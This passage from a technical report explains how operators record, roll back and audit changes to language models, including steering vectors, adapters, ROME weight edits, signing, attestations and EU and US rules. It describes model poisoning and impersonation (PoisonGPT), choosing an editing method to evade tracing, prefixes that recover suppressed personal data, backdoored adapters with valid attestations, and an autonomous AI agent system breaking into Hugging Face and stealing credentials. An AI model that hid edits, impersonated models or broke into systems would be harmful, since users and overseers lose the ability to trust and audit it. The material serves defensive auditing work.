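OpenAI's stopgap is worth copying. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced the harm before the old model was ready. An operator could similarly lower a vector's coefficient while preparing a full rollback. But the stopgap creates another untested configuration, so it needs its own manifest and, like other emergency changes, an expiry time.

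Relying on users to notice problems is the practice that transfers least well to small operators. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one user in 100,000 had complained about the sycophantic model, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a company whose adapter serves 2,000 people would have about a 2% chance of receiving one. An operator of that size should run a fixed set of test prompts against the live service every day and after each change, and compare the answers with those from the approved version.

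## Can a change be undone, with or without a record?

An operator who has kept the right files can usually undo a steering vector, an adapter or a weight edit exactly, so that the weights and settings have the same hashes as before. Without those files, the operator can often stop the model from giving an edited answer but cannot confirm that the result matches the original. Even an exact rollback takes time. OpenAI still had the earlier GPT-4o but needed about a day to restore it.

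### Switching off a vector or an adapter

A steering vector and an unmerged adapter both leave the base weights unchanged, so the operator can undo either one simply by no longer applying it. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for a widely used model library, describes how to load, switch and delete adapters on top of a pretrained model. To restore a previous adapter, the operator can load a frozen revision, such as MinT's, which has the same bytes that customers used before.

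However, the effects of a steering vector or adapter can remain after it is removed. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value, which the layer uses again when processing later tokens. Servers keep these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

If an operator adds a steering vector after layer 20 of a 40-layer model and switches it off 3,000 tokens into a conversation, the cached keys and values in layers 21 to 40 still come from steered activations, and new tokens attend to them. The model's next answer may therefore differ from the one it would have given without steering, even though the vector is gone and the weights are unchanged.

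Many servers also share cached states between requests that start with the same text, such as a long system prompt. If a server looks up these states by text alone, it can reuse states from before a rollback for a request made after it. The operator should clear the affected cache during a rollback. Labeling each cached state with the hash of the configuration that produced it is more reliable, because no other configuration can then reuse it. In the example above, the model would then have to process the 3,000 tokens again.

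Clearing the cache leaves the text of the conversation in place. If a vector made the model bring up expense management in its last ten answers, the unsteered model will read those answers and may keep raising the topic. Saved summaries and memory features can carry the effect into new conversations. With a per-request log, the operator can find and remove the answers produced with the withdrawn vector, or advise affected customers to start new conversations. Engineers should test a rollback in new conversations with an empty cache, or they may mistake the vector's remaining effects for a fault in the base model.

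### Why subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the base

Merging stores only the sum W + BA. In exact arithmetic, an operator could recover W by subtracting BA. But computers round each stored weight, which can destroy information needed to recover W.

Suppose an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only numbers that are 0.0078125 apart, so 1.003 rounds back to 1.0 and the merge leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 to undo the merge gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375 because the representable numbers just below 1 are 0.00390625 apart. The attempted undo therefore lowers the weight by about 0.0039, which is more than the 0.003 the adapter was meant to add.

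| Step | Exact result | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add 0.003 | 1.003 | 1.0 |
| Subtract 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.99609375 |

Subtracting in a more precise format doesn't help, because the merge has already discarded the 0.003, so the result would be 0.997. If the operator had also stored the merged weights in a four-byte format, subtraction would have come within about a ten-millionth of 1.0. That is close enough for most purposes, although the file's hash might still differ from the original's.

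Rounding during a merge can noticeably change a model's answers. A developer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output* found that only about 10% of the final activations were identical after merging. A reply called some loss of precision "inevitable".

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and unmerged models more systematically. Under criteria set in advance, a merged model passed only if it gave the same answers as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and differed by at most 0.02 on three main measures. Only three of 51 trained models passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and merging weakened one training method in particular, probably because rounding erased its many small weight changes.

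The loss is greater when the base uses fewer bits. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a model with 4-bit weights, in which the steps between representable values are larger than a typical adapter's changes. Merging the adapter and rounding again kept 34% of its effect on one attention matrix and 2% on another matrix. The developers therefore ship the adapter as a separate 42 MB file and never alter the base, so rollback only requires swapping files.

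An operator may try to roll back a change that never fully took effect. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports that most of a standard LoRA adapter's benchmark gain vanished once the developers had merged it and served the model. An operator who had tested only the unmerged adapter would have results for a different model from the one customers used.

The simple remedy is to keep the original weights and restore them. One copy of the base is enough for every adapter trained on it. After restoring the file, the operator should compare its hash with the recorded one before sending traffic to the server. The record should also include the hash of each merged model, because another version of the merging software might round differently and produce a slightly different model from the same base and adapter.

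### Removing one weight edit among many

Restoring saved weights also undoes a single weight edit. Undoing an edit is harder when a model has hundreds of them and one turns out to be wrong.

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. It treats the output matrix of an MLP as a memory that pairs keys with values. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in the KV cache.) To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key k\* from the activations for "Space Needle" and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix W to

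W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it limits interference with other memories. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the wanted output, v\*, and the current output, Wk\*. Multiplying W' by k\* gives exactly v\*.

Each edit depends on the ones before it because Λ contains the current W. The earlier example of two interfering edits uses this formula without C. The first edit adds (1, 0) to weights of (0, 0). The second must make the input (1, 1) produce 0, so it adds (−0.5, −0.5) to cancel the first edit's effect on that input.

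If the team then withdraws the first edit by subtracting its recorded change, (1, 0), the weights become (−0.5, −0.5), and the input (1, 1) produces −1 instead of 0. This unintentionally breaks the second edit, which had been correcting for the first. The original weights of (0, 0) would have given the right answer without the second edit.

Subtracting the edits in reverse order avoids this problem and restores the original weights, apart from rounding. To remove an earlier edit and keep the later ones, the team should restore a copy saved before the unwanted edit and redo the others in order. With 1,000 edits and a copy saved after every hundred, removing edit 950 means redoing 99 edits. Removing edit 3 means starting from the original weights and redoing 999.

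A record should include everything needed to redo an edit exactly. For ROME, that means the fact, the data used to compute C, and either the random seed or the 50 randomly generated token sequences. ROME averages the key over texts in which these sequences precede the subject, so different sequences produce a slightly different key. The team also has to retest the edits it keeps and reapplies, since ROME now computes them from different weights. Meng and colleagues edited one fact at a time and did not present ROME as a practical method for large-scale changes, so their experiments don't show how well reapplying a set of edits would work.

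### Keeping edits outside the weights

A team that expects to withdraw edits can avoid changing the weights. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that attaches a list of edits, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry contains a saved activation (the key), a replacement value and a radius. The software finds the key nearest to each new activation. If the activation lies within that key's radius, the software passes on the replacement value; otherwise the layer works as usual. Deleting an entry therefore restores the original behaviour in that region.

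Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model using only 137 keys. Afterwards, the model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72 before editing.

Sharing keys makes GRACE efficient but complicates rollback. Each key in this test served about seven edits on average, so deleting a key could withdraw several corrections. Adding an entry can also change an older one. Suppose an existing key has a radius of 3 and the team adds an edit with a different answer at a distance of 2. GRACE sets both radii to 1 so that the two regions don't overlap. If the team later deletes the new entry, the old key's radius stays at 1, and an input at a distance of 2.5 from that key no longer gets the correction it used to get.

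A team can undo an edit by saving the codebook before each edit and restoring the saved version. The codebook for all 1,000 edits holds 210,569 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte.

GRACE has other drawbacks. The edited model took 1.32 times as long to answer in one test, and edits don't spread to related facts. If a team changes the model's answer for the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID, its answer for the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

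*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes a method that uses keys to choose between small LoRA modules. In the reported examples, deleting an edit's key restored the base model's prediction, and the edits whose keys remained still worked.

### Finding a missing original

A team may have no record of a change if it overwrote its only copy of a model or downloaded an edited one from a public hub. Its best option is still to find the original. If the original is public, the team can download it and subtract its weights from the edited model's to see exactly which ones differ. After a small weight edit, almost every tensor will match byte for byte, which is close to proof that the team has found the right original.

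Fine-tuning can change every tensor, so a byte comparison says little about whether one model descends from another. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test for this case. It needs the weights of the suspected parent, θ_P, the weights of the child, θ_C, and the weights from which the parent's own training started, θ₀. From these it builds a third model:

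θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The method uses a parent model, a child model and a third model that should represent what the child lost or altered during fine-tuning. It gives probe inputs to all three and turns their responses into vectors. If the child descends from the parent, the child's vector plus the third model's vector should roughly equal the parent's. The method accepts the claim of descent when the similarity between that sum and the parent's vector exceeds a threshold.

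Shang and colleagues designed the test for disputes, such as when a company suspects someone of releasing a disguised copy of its model. They report that it works on image classifiers, image generators and language models, even after attempts to hide the connection. But their theorem makes this consistency a necessary condition for descent, so failing the test is evidence against a claim of descent, while passing it doesn't prove the claim.

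The test also helps little in finding a small edit. If only one matrix differs, θ_P − θ_C is zero almost everywhere and the third model is nearly identical to the untrained one. An investigator could conclude that the edited model belongs to the right family but could not tell what somebody had changed.

### Reading an edit from the weights

If the original can't be found, an investigator first has to establish whether anyone edited the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) was the first work to pose this as a task. It used a simple classifier to detect whether a given fact had been edited, based on the model's internal state and next-token probabilities for that fact. It tested four editing methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old models.

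The classifier relies partly on the model's overconfidence in edited facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPT2-XL, the average probability was 0.045 for an original fact and 0.87 for a fact edited with ROME. The difference was far smaller on the newer Llama 3.2, where both probabilities were below 0.001. The 2024 method also needs a list of facts to check, which an investigator seldom has for an unfamiliar model.

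The same four researchers later removed the need for a list. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to infer the edited answer, such as "Paris", from the changed matrix alone. They made 600 practice edits and saved each edited matrix. They then put these matrices into the model one at a time, gave it five meaningless tokens as input, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the edited answer. The investigator can then insert a suspect matrix and read the model's output.

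The method identified the right answer for 99.4% of ROME edits on GPT2-XL and 91.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. For kinds of facts absent from the training, its accuracy on Qwen was 87.5%. These results show that a ROME edit leaves its answer readable in the weights.

But an investigator who learns the new answer, "Paris", still doesn't know that the edit concerned the Space Needle. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as a location or an employer. With 30 types to choose from, its accuracy was 65% on GPT2-XL but only 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

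Tracing also failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, a newer editing method: it recovered the right answer in 1.9% of cases on GPT2-XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights. Someone who wanted to hide an edit could choose AlphaEdit for this reason.

Another limit is that the practice edits start from the unedited model, which an investigator without a record may not have. An investigator who has it can find the changed weights by subtracting its weights from the edited model's, and tracing could then help describe the numeric difference in words.

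### Reversing an edit without the original

Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits needs no training and no information about the edit. It splits the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by their singular values:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

An edit has to be strong to override the model's existing answer, so it should show up in the first few pieces. The method deletes the first k pieces and keeps the rest. On GPT2-XL, the first piece was almost parallel to the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). On Llama 3, no piece exceeded 0.37, so the edit was spread over several.

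A small example shows why this removes an edit more easily than it restores the original:

```
      1   0             10   0             0   0
W =   0   2      W' =    0   2      W'' =  0   2
```

The edit adds 9 to the top-left entry of W, changing it from 1 to 10. The resulting matrix, W', has singular values 10 and 2. Deleting the component with singular value 10 gives W'', which removes both the edit and the original 1. Someone with a record of the edit could have subtracted 9 and kept the 1.

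The experiments show the same pattern. Youssef and colleagues tested 310 ROME edits on each of four models and deleted up to 15 pieces. For each model, the table uses the number of deleted pieces (k) that restored the most original answers.

| Model | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% | about 4% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% | about 18% |
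| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | about 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 26.1% | about 11% |

An edit counts as removed if the model stops giving the edited answer, but the original answer counts as restored only if the model's new answer begins with the same token. For example, an edit to Llama 3 changed the musician Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium. The original model had answered Canada, but after the reversal the model answered the United States, so the edit was removed without restoring the original answer. Without a record, nobody could have told from that answer that the reversal had gone wrong.

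The best results also depend on choosing the right number of pieces to delete, k. Youssef and colleagues could choose k by comparing the answers with those of the original model, which an investigator in the field could not do. With an editing method called MEND on GPT2-XL, deleting one piece restored 74% of the original answers, but deleting three restored only 20%. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result was 64% and required deleting 2,162 pieces, more than half of each edited matrix.

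Most of the experiments used a single edit, and the newest models date from 2024. When the researchers made 1,000 edits at once with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, the best reversal rates were 59% on GPT-J, 67% on Mistral 7B and 47% on Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing ROME edits did no measurable harm to Llama 3's performance on six general language tests.

Deleting the strongest pieces removes every edit in the matrix, including the useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only chosen edits. Instead of deleting a whole piece, their method learns which entries of its vectors to shrink. In one test they made 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 and then reversed 50 of them:

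| Method | Chosen facts that match the original model | Other edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 28% | 100% |
| Delete the strongest pieces | 79% | 31% |
| Edit the chosen facts back | 76% | 91% |
| Shrink selected entries | 76% | 84% |

The first row shows 28% because the test used rephrased questions, and some edits had never worked on those. Selective shrinking kept far more of the other edits than wholesale deletion did. Editing the chosen facts back, a simpler approach, did even better here but worse on a second set of facts. With MEMIT edits on the same model, selective shrinking restored 59% of the chosen facts and kept only 55% of the rest.

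Jiang and colleagues assume the investigator already knows which facts to reverse. They also don't have the original model as a target, so they use as a guide the edited model with its strongest components removed. Any mistakes in the guide carry over to the result.

### Why the old answer is still there

Reversal is possible because these edits seem to suppress the old fact without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues found that a ROME or MEMIT edit makes the MLP write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. Attention in later layers then concentrates on this signal instead of the original fact, which other parts of the model still store.

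A single trained mask can reverse many ROME edits by setting between 10% and 15% of the edited matrix's weights to zero. On edits that were not used in training, it made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 79% on Llama 3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5. Applying the mask before editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, which suggests that very different edits depend on the same weights.

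The mask doesn't restore the original weights, and it can do further damage. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. MEMIT edits raised Llama 3.2's perplexity from 9.46 to 10.78, and applying the mask raised it to 12.53. The mask therefore moved the model further from the original on this measure, so a team that reverses an edit this way has to test the result.

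An edited model can give its old answers again without any further change to its weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 edited facts to train a short prefix of 16 vectors to place before a question. On a separate 1,000 edited facts, the prefix recovered the original model's answer 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone who has it can type into a chat window, recovered 49%.

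Training the prefix requires the edited model's weights and the original model's answers, so an outsider can't easily produce one for a closed commercial model. A similar prefix also improved recall of facts in unedited models, so part of its effect may come from improving fact retrieval in general.

These results matter most when an edit is meant to delete something. Baser and colleagues mention removing personal information as one use of model editing, although their tests used ordinary facts. If a company edits a model to stop it giving out somebody's home address, the address may appear to be gone in a normal test even though a suitable prefix can still retrieve it. The company should record such an edit as suppression and keep a filter on the model's outputs until it has retrained the model without the address.

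## What do security standards and laws require to be recorded?

A record of a change is useful in an investigation only if nobody has secretly altered it. An engineer who released a faulty adapter could replace its files and edit the accompanying manifest so that the hashes match. Software companies have long used signatures, attestations and public logs to guard against such tampering, and several groups have now adapted these tools to models. The laws discussed below require companies to document some changes, but mostly let them choose the technical form of the record.

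### Signing an adapter

Suppose a team wants to protect revision 8 of its customer-support adapter, which consists of a weights file and a configuration file. It starts by computing a SHA-256 hash of each file, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one byte of a file gives a different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. But a hash identifies only a file's bytes, so if an attacker replaces both the adapter and the list of hashes, the new files will pass the check.

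To prevent this, the team signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a signing format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works with any model format and can cover several files, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project. Revision 8 needs a signature that covers several files because its configuration file affects its strength.

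The signing software produces a bundle, which *model-signing 1.1.1* describes as holding the signed contents and the material needed to check them. Before loading revision 8, a server hashes the adapter's files again, compares the hashes with the signed list and checks the signature. If somebody has replaced the configuration file, its hash won't match the list, or if they have changed the list as well, the signature won't match.

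The server must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer, since anyone can create a key and sign a file with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives example commands in which the person verifying a model supplies the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. Sigstore links each signature to an account, so the team has no long-lived key to guard. Teams can also use their own keys or certificates.

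Verifying a model's signature confirms that the files are the ones somebody signed. Verification would succeed even if the engineer had signed the wrong revision or trained the model on poisoned data. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that verification confirms a model is exactly what its creators intended.

For a steering vector, the team should sign the manifest as well as the vector file, because a signature on the file alone would remain valid if the coefficient changed from 0.55 to 5. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

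### Attesting how the adapter was made

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as how it was made. The open framework in-toto defines a general format in which each statement gives the artifact's name and hash, followed by a set of claims. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines claims about a build, including the system that ran it, its settings and its inputs. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that OMS signatures, SLSA attestations and bills of materials can all be in-toto statements.

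A simplified SLSA attestation for revision 8 might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "adapter weights", "sha256": "5c90..."},
    {"name": "adapter config", "sha256": "e17b..."}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {"rank": 8, "steps": 240},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "base model", "sha256": "4b1e..."},
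        {"name": "training data", "sha256": "0fa6..."},
        {"name": "training code", "gitCommit": "7e21..."}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": "training-cluster-2",
      "finishedOn": "2026-12-01T09:40:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

Unlike the configuration files of public adapters, the attestation identifies the exact base weights. If somebody finds poisoned examples in dataset 0fa6, the team can also look up every adapter whose attestation lists that dataset's hash.

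*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of what happens without such links. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models.

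SLSA has three build levels. At level 1, an attestation only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to prevent the jobs it runs from accessing the signing key. Even at level 3, the list of inputs is best effort. An attestation can therefore omit the base model and still conform, so a team that serves adapters should require that entry.

Cesarano and Monperrus identify a more basic weakness, which is that repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights, partly because the order of additions varies between runs. An independent party can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes, but that check rarely works for trained weights. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored adapter with a valid attestation. A clean second run would not expose the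 backdoor, because it would not match an honest adapter either.

This objection is weaker for steering vectors and some weight edits. Averaging activations over 70 pairs of sentences involves no random training, so an auditor with the same base model, sentences and code can recompute the vector and should get almost exactly the same direction. A cosine similarity well below 1 between the two vectors would suggest that the attestation is wrong. The auditor can also repeat a merge, or a ROME edit whose random sequences the team recorded. The auditor can't check a trained adapter this way, but Cesarano and Monperrus suggest verifying the repeatable steps around the training, such as data preparation and compression.

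SLSA's list of inputs can hold the hashes of four merged adapters, so their description of in-toto and SLSA as frameworks for artifacts with a single parent seems too strong. The strength of each adapter would have to go in the parameters, and SLSA has no standard name for it.

### A log that exposes later changes

Somebody with access to the signing key could still replace an old attestation with a new one and backdate it. An append-only log makes this detectable. Suppose a log has four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d. The log software hashes a and b together to get p, hashes c and d together to get q, and hashes p and q together to get a single value, the root:

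```
          root
         /    \
        p      q
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
```

Changing the entry behind c changes q, and therefore the root, so anyone who saved the old root can detect the change. New entries also change the root, but the operator can supply a short proof that the new log contains all of the old one. The operator only needs to supply d and p to prove that c is in the log, because anyone can recompute the root from them. In a log with a million entries, this second kind of proof takes about 20 hashes.

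Sigstore runs a public log of this kind. A company that wants to keep its adapter names private could run its own log and publish only the root each day. If the company kept every copy of the root to itself, it could rewrite the log and compute a new root undetected.

If an engineer attaches a steering vector directly to a server without logging it, the log will be incomplete but still consistent, so no one can detect the change from the log alone. The server should therefore reject any modification that has no log entry.

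Old signatures also remain valid. If the team withdraws revision 7 because it gives unsafe answers, an attacker can put it back and it will still pass the signature, attestation and log checks. The server therefore also needs a current list of permitted revisions from the registry.

### When a faulty model passes every check

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily someone could pass off an edited model as the original. It used ROME to make GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model answered most other questions normally. On ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 points. Mithril uploaded the model, called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

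Comparing hashes with the real GPT-J would have exposed the edit, but someone who trusted the page had no reason to compare them. A signature would have helped only if the downloader had required it to be EleutherAI's. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT with its own key, truthfully attested that it had applied ROME to GPT-J, and entered both statements in a public log. Every check would have passed, and the model would still have given the wrong answer. A signature identifies the signer, so a customer can decide whether to trust them and knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

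This kind of impersonation still happens. infosecge (2026) reports that a fake repository for OpenAI's Privacy Filter copied the real model's description almost word for word. The repository delivered malware rather than edited weights, but the same identity check would have helped.

A correctly named page can also be unsafe if somebody breaks into the hub. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure and stole credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents gained write access to source-code repositories, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped.

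Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company verified its published packages and container images as clean. For public models, it states only that the company found "no evidence of tampering", a weaker claim because it depends on how thoroughly anyone could look. The incident shows why a model's owner should sign it with a key kept outside the hub, so that customers can check their copies after a break-in.

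More model hubs are adopting signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS is now part of NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system for detecting tampering with media files to datasets, software and models.

### Can a bill of materials describe a modification?

A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a system. The two main machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0 have no dedicated type for an adapter, a steering vector or a weight edit, but a team can describe each of them with more general fields:

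| Modification | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 | Details without a standard field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A model component that depends on the base | An AI package that depends on the base | Matrices modified, scale |
| Steering vector | A data component with custom properties | A file linked to the base, with a comment | Layer, coefficient, token positions |
| Weight edit | A model with the original as its ancestor, and a patch | An AI package that descends from the original | Tensors changed, method |

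CycloneDX's patch entry suits weight edits well, although its designers had source code in mind. It can contain a diff or a link to one. For Astra's edit of Qwen, the diff could be the 2,176 numbers that describe the edit, plus the column positions.

The general fields in the table let a team record the link between an adapter and its base, although Cesarano and Monperrus argue that no dependency specification expresses this link and that bills of materials describe artifacts without connecting them. Their criticism is fairer about enforcement, since neither format requires a server to check the link and reject a mismatched adapter. Custom fields also make inventories harder to compare. If one team writes "coefficient" and another writes "alpha" for the same thing, a comparison tool won't match them.

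### Would the law catch a rank-one edit?

A rank-one edit is a good test of a legal rule because it can change a model's behaviour substantially while using almost no computing power. The relevant EU and US rules treat it very differently:

| Rule | What decides | Would it catch the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Effect on compliance or purpose, unless planned | Yes, if somebody measures the effect, but not before December 2027 |
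| EU, modified general-purpose models | Computing power used | Almost certainly not |
| US, medical devices with an approved change plan | Whether the plan covers the change | Yes, if the edit is outside the plan |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit. The provider of such a system must keep technical documentation that describes relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The system must also automatically log events, including those that help identify risks and substantial modifications.

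The Act's logging article doesn't require a hash of the model or its configuration, so a company's logs might comply without identifying which steering vector was active. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer. An investigator who discovers a bad edit after a year might find a description of it but no record of the requests it affected.

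These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, systems classified by their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those covered by product-safety law by 2 August 2028. The original deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponing the dates took effect in July 2026.

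Once the rules apply, a "substantial modification" will legally make a system a new one, and the provider will have to reassess its compliance. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system.

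The definition of a substantial modification sets no minimum size for a change. Suppose a company uses a rank-one edit to stop a CV-screening model from getting stuck in loops, and the edit also lowers the scores of older applicants. The edit would probably count as a substantial modification, because it makes the system less accurate for one group in a way that was not foreseen in the original assessment. If it only stopped the loops, it would probably count as maintenance. A change's effect is the right criterion, but a company that tests only for loops won't discover the lower scores or know that it needs a new assessment.

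Schnurr applies the same reasoning to settings. For example, an HR department that adjusts scoring weights through the vendor's interface may change the system's risks without changing any code or training data. Raising a steering coefficient is similar. Schnurr recommends that official guidance list the kinds of change that matter, including fine-tuning, unlearning, revised system prompts and altered safeguards. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

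If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and assessed at the start don't count as substantial. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the original assessment. A plan that allowed "periodic adjustments to model weights" would cover almost any edit, whereas an auditor could check edits against a plan that named the layers, the maximum strength and the tests.

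A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update to the first system shifts the scores and makes the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. It may be that neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen with two steering vectors in one model.

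### The compute test for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that modifies somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

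A rank-one edit uses far less compute than this threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 34 million operations, and the threshold is about 10¹⁷ times higher.

Finding the edit takes much more computing power than applying it, but still far too little to reach the threshold. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A search that processed 100 million tokens with a 70-billion-weight model would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and even 10,000 such searches would reach only about 4% of the threshold. Training an adapter on the same amount of text might take three times as many operations as one search, so ordinary adapters also fall below the threshold.

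The compute threshold is only an indicator. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the underlying condition is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A tiny edit that stopped a model from refusing requests about biological weapons could arguably meet that condition. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and its FAQ presents the compute threshold as the test. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

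A high threshold makes sense because, without one, thousands of small developers who fine-tune open models would take on duties meant for the companies that train them. However, the Commission also limits a modifier's documentation to the changes made and the new training data, which might fill a page for a rank-one edit. The rule therefore exempts the modifications that would be easiest to document, including some with large effects.

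The original provider has no such exemption. It must keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A provider must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A steering vector that deliberately weakened some answers, as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard may have done, would arguably belong in that information. But the authorities receive the fuller documentation only on request, so the public might never learn of the change.

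### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers obtain approval for future changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer follows it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

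Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain a model that drafts X-ray reports, as long as the model still mentions at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of scans. An engineer then makes a rank-one edit to shorten the reports. The plan allows only retraining, so it doesn't cover this edit, even if the edited model mentions 97% of the fractures. The company must then follow the FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The edit might require one if the shorter reports leave out uncertain findings.

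The company could instead have included such edits in its plan, with limits on the layers and strength and a test for omitted findings. It would then have had to set the pass marks in advance. This approach handles small edits better than a compute threshold, because the manufacturer has to justify each kind of change it wants to make, whatever its size. But it covers only medical devices, and it relies on the manufacturer to recognise when an edit is outside the plan. A company whose engineers treat steering vectors as ordinary configuration might never check whether the plan covers them.

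## What would an adequate audit trail contain?

The audit trail proposed below combines existing templates for model changes with fields suggested by the studies and incidents above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

An audit trail is adequate if an investigator who starts with a single request can use it to answer five questions:

1. What was running for this request?
2. How did it differ from the previous version?
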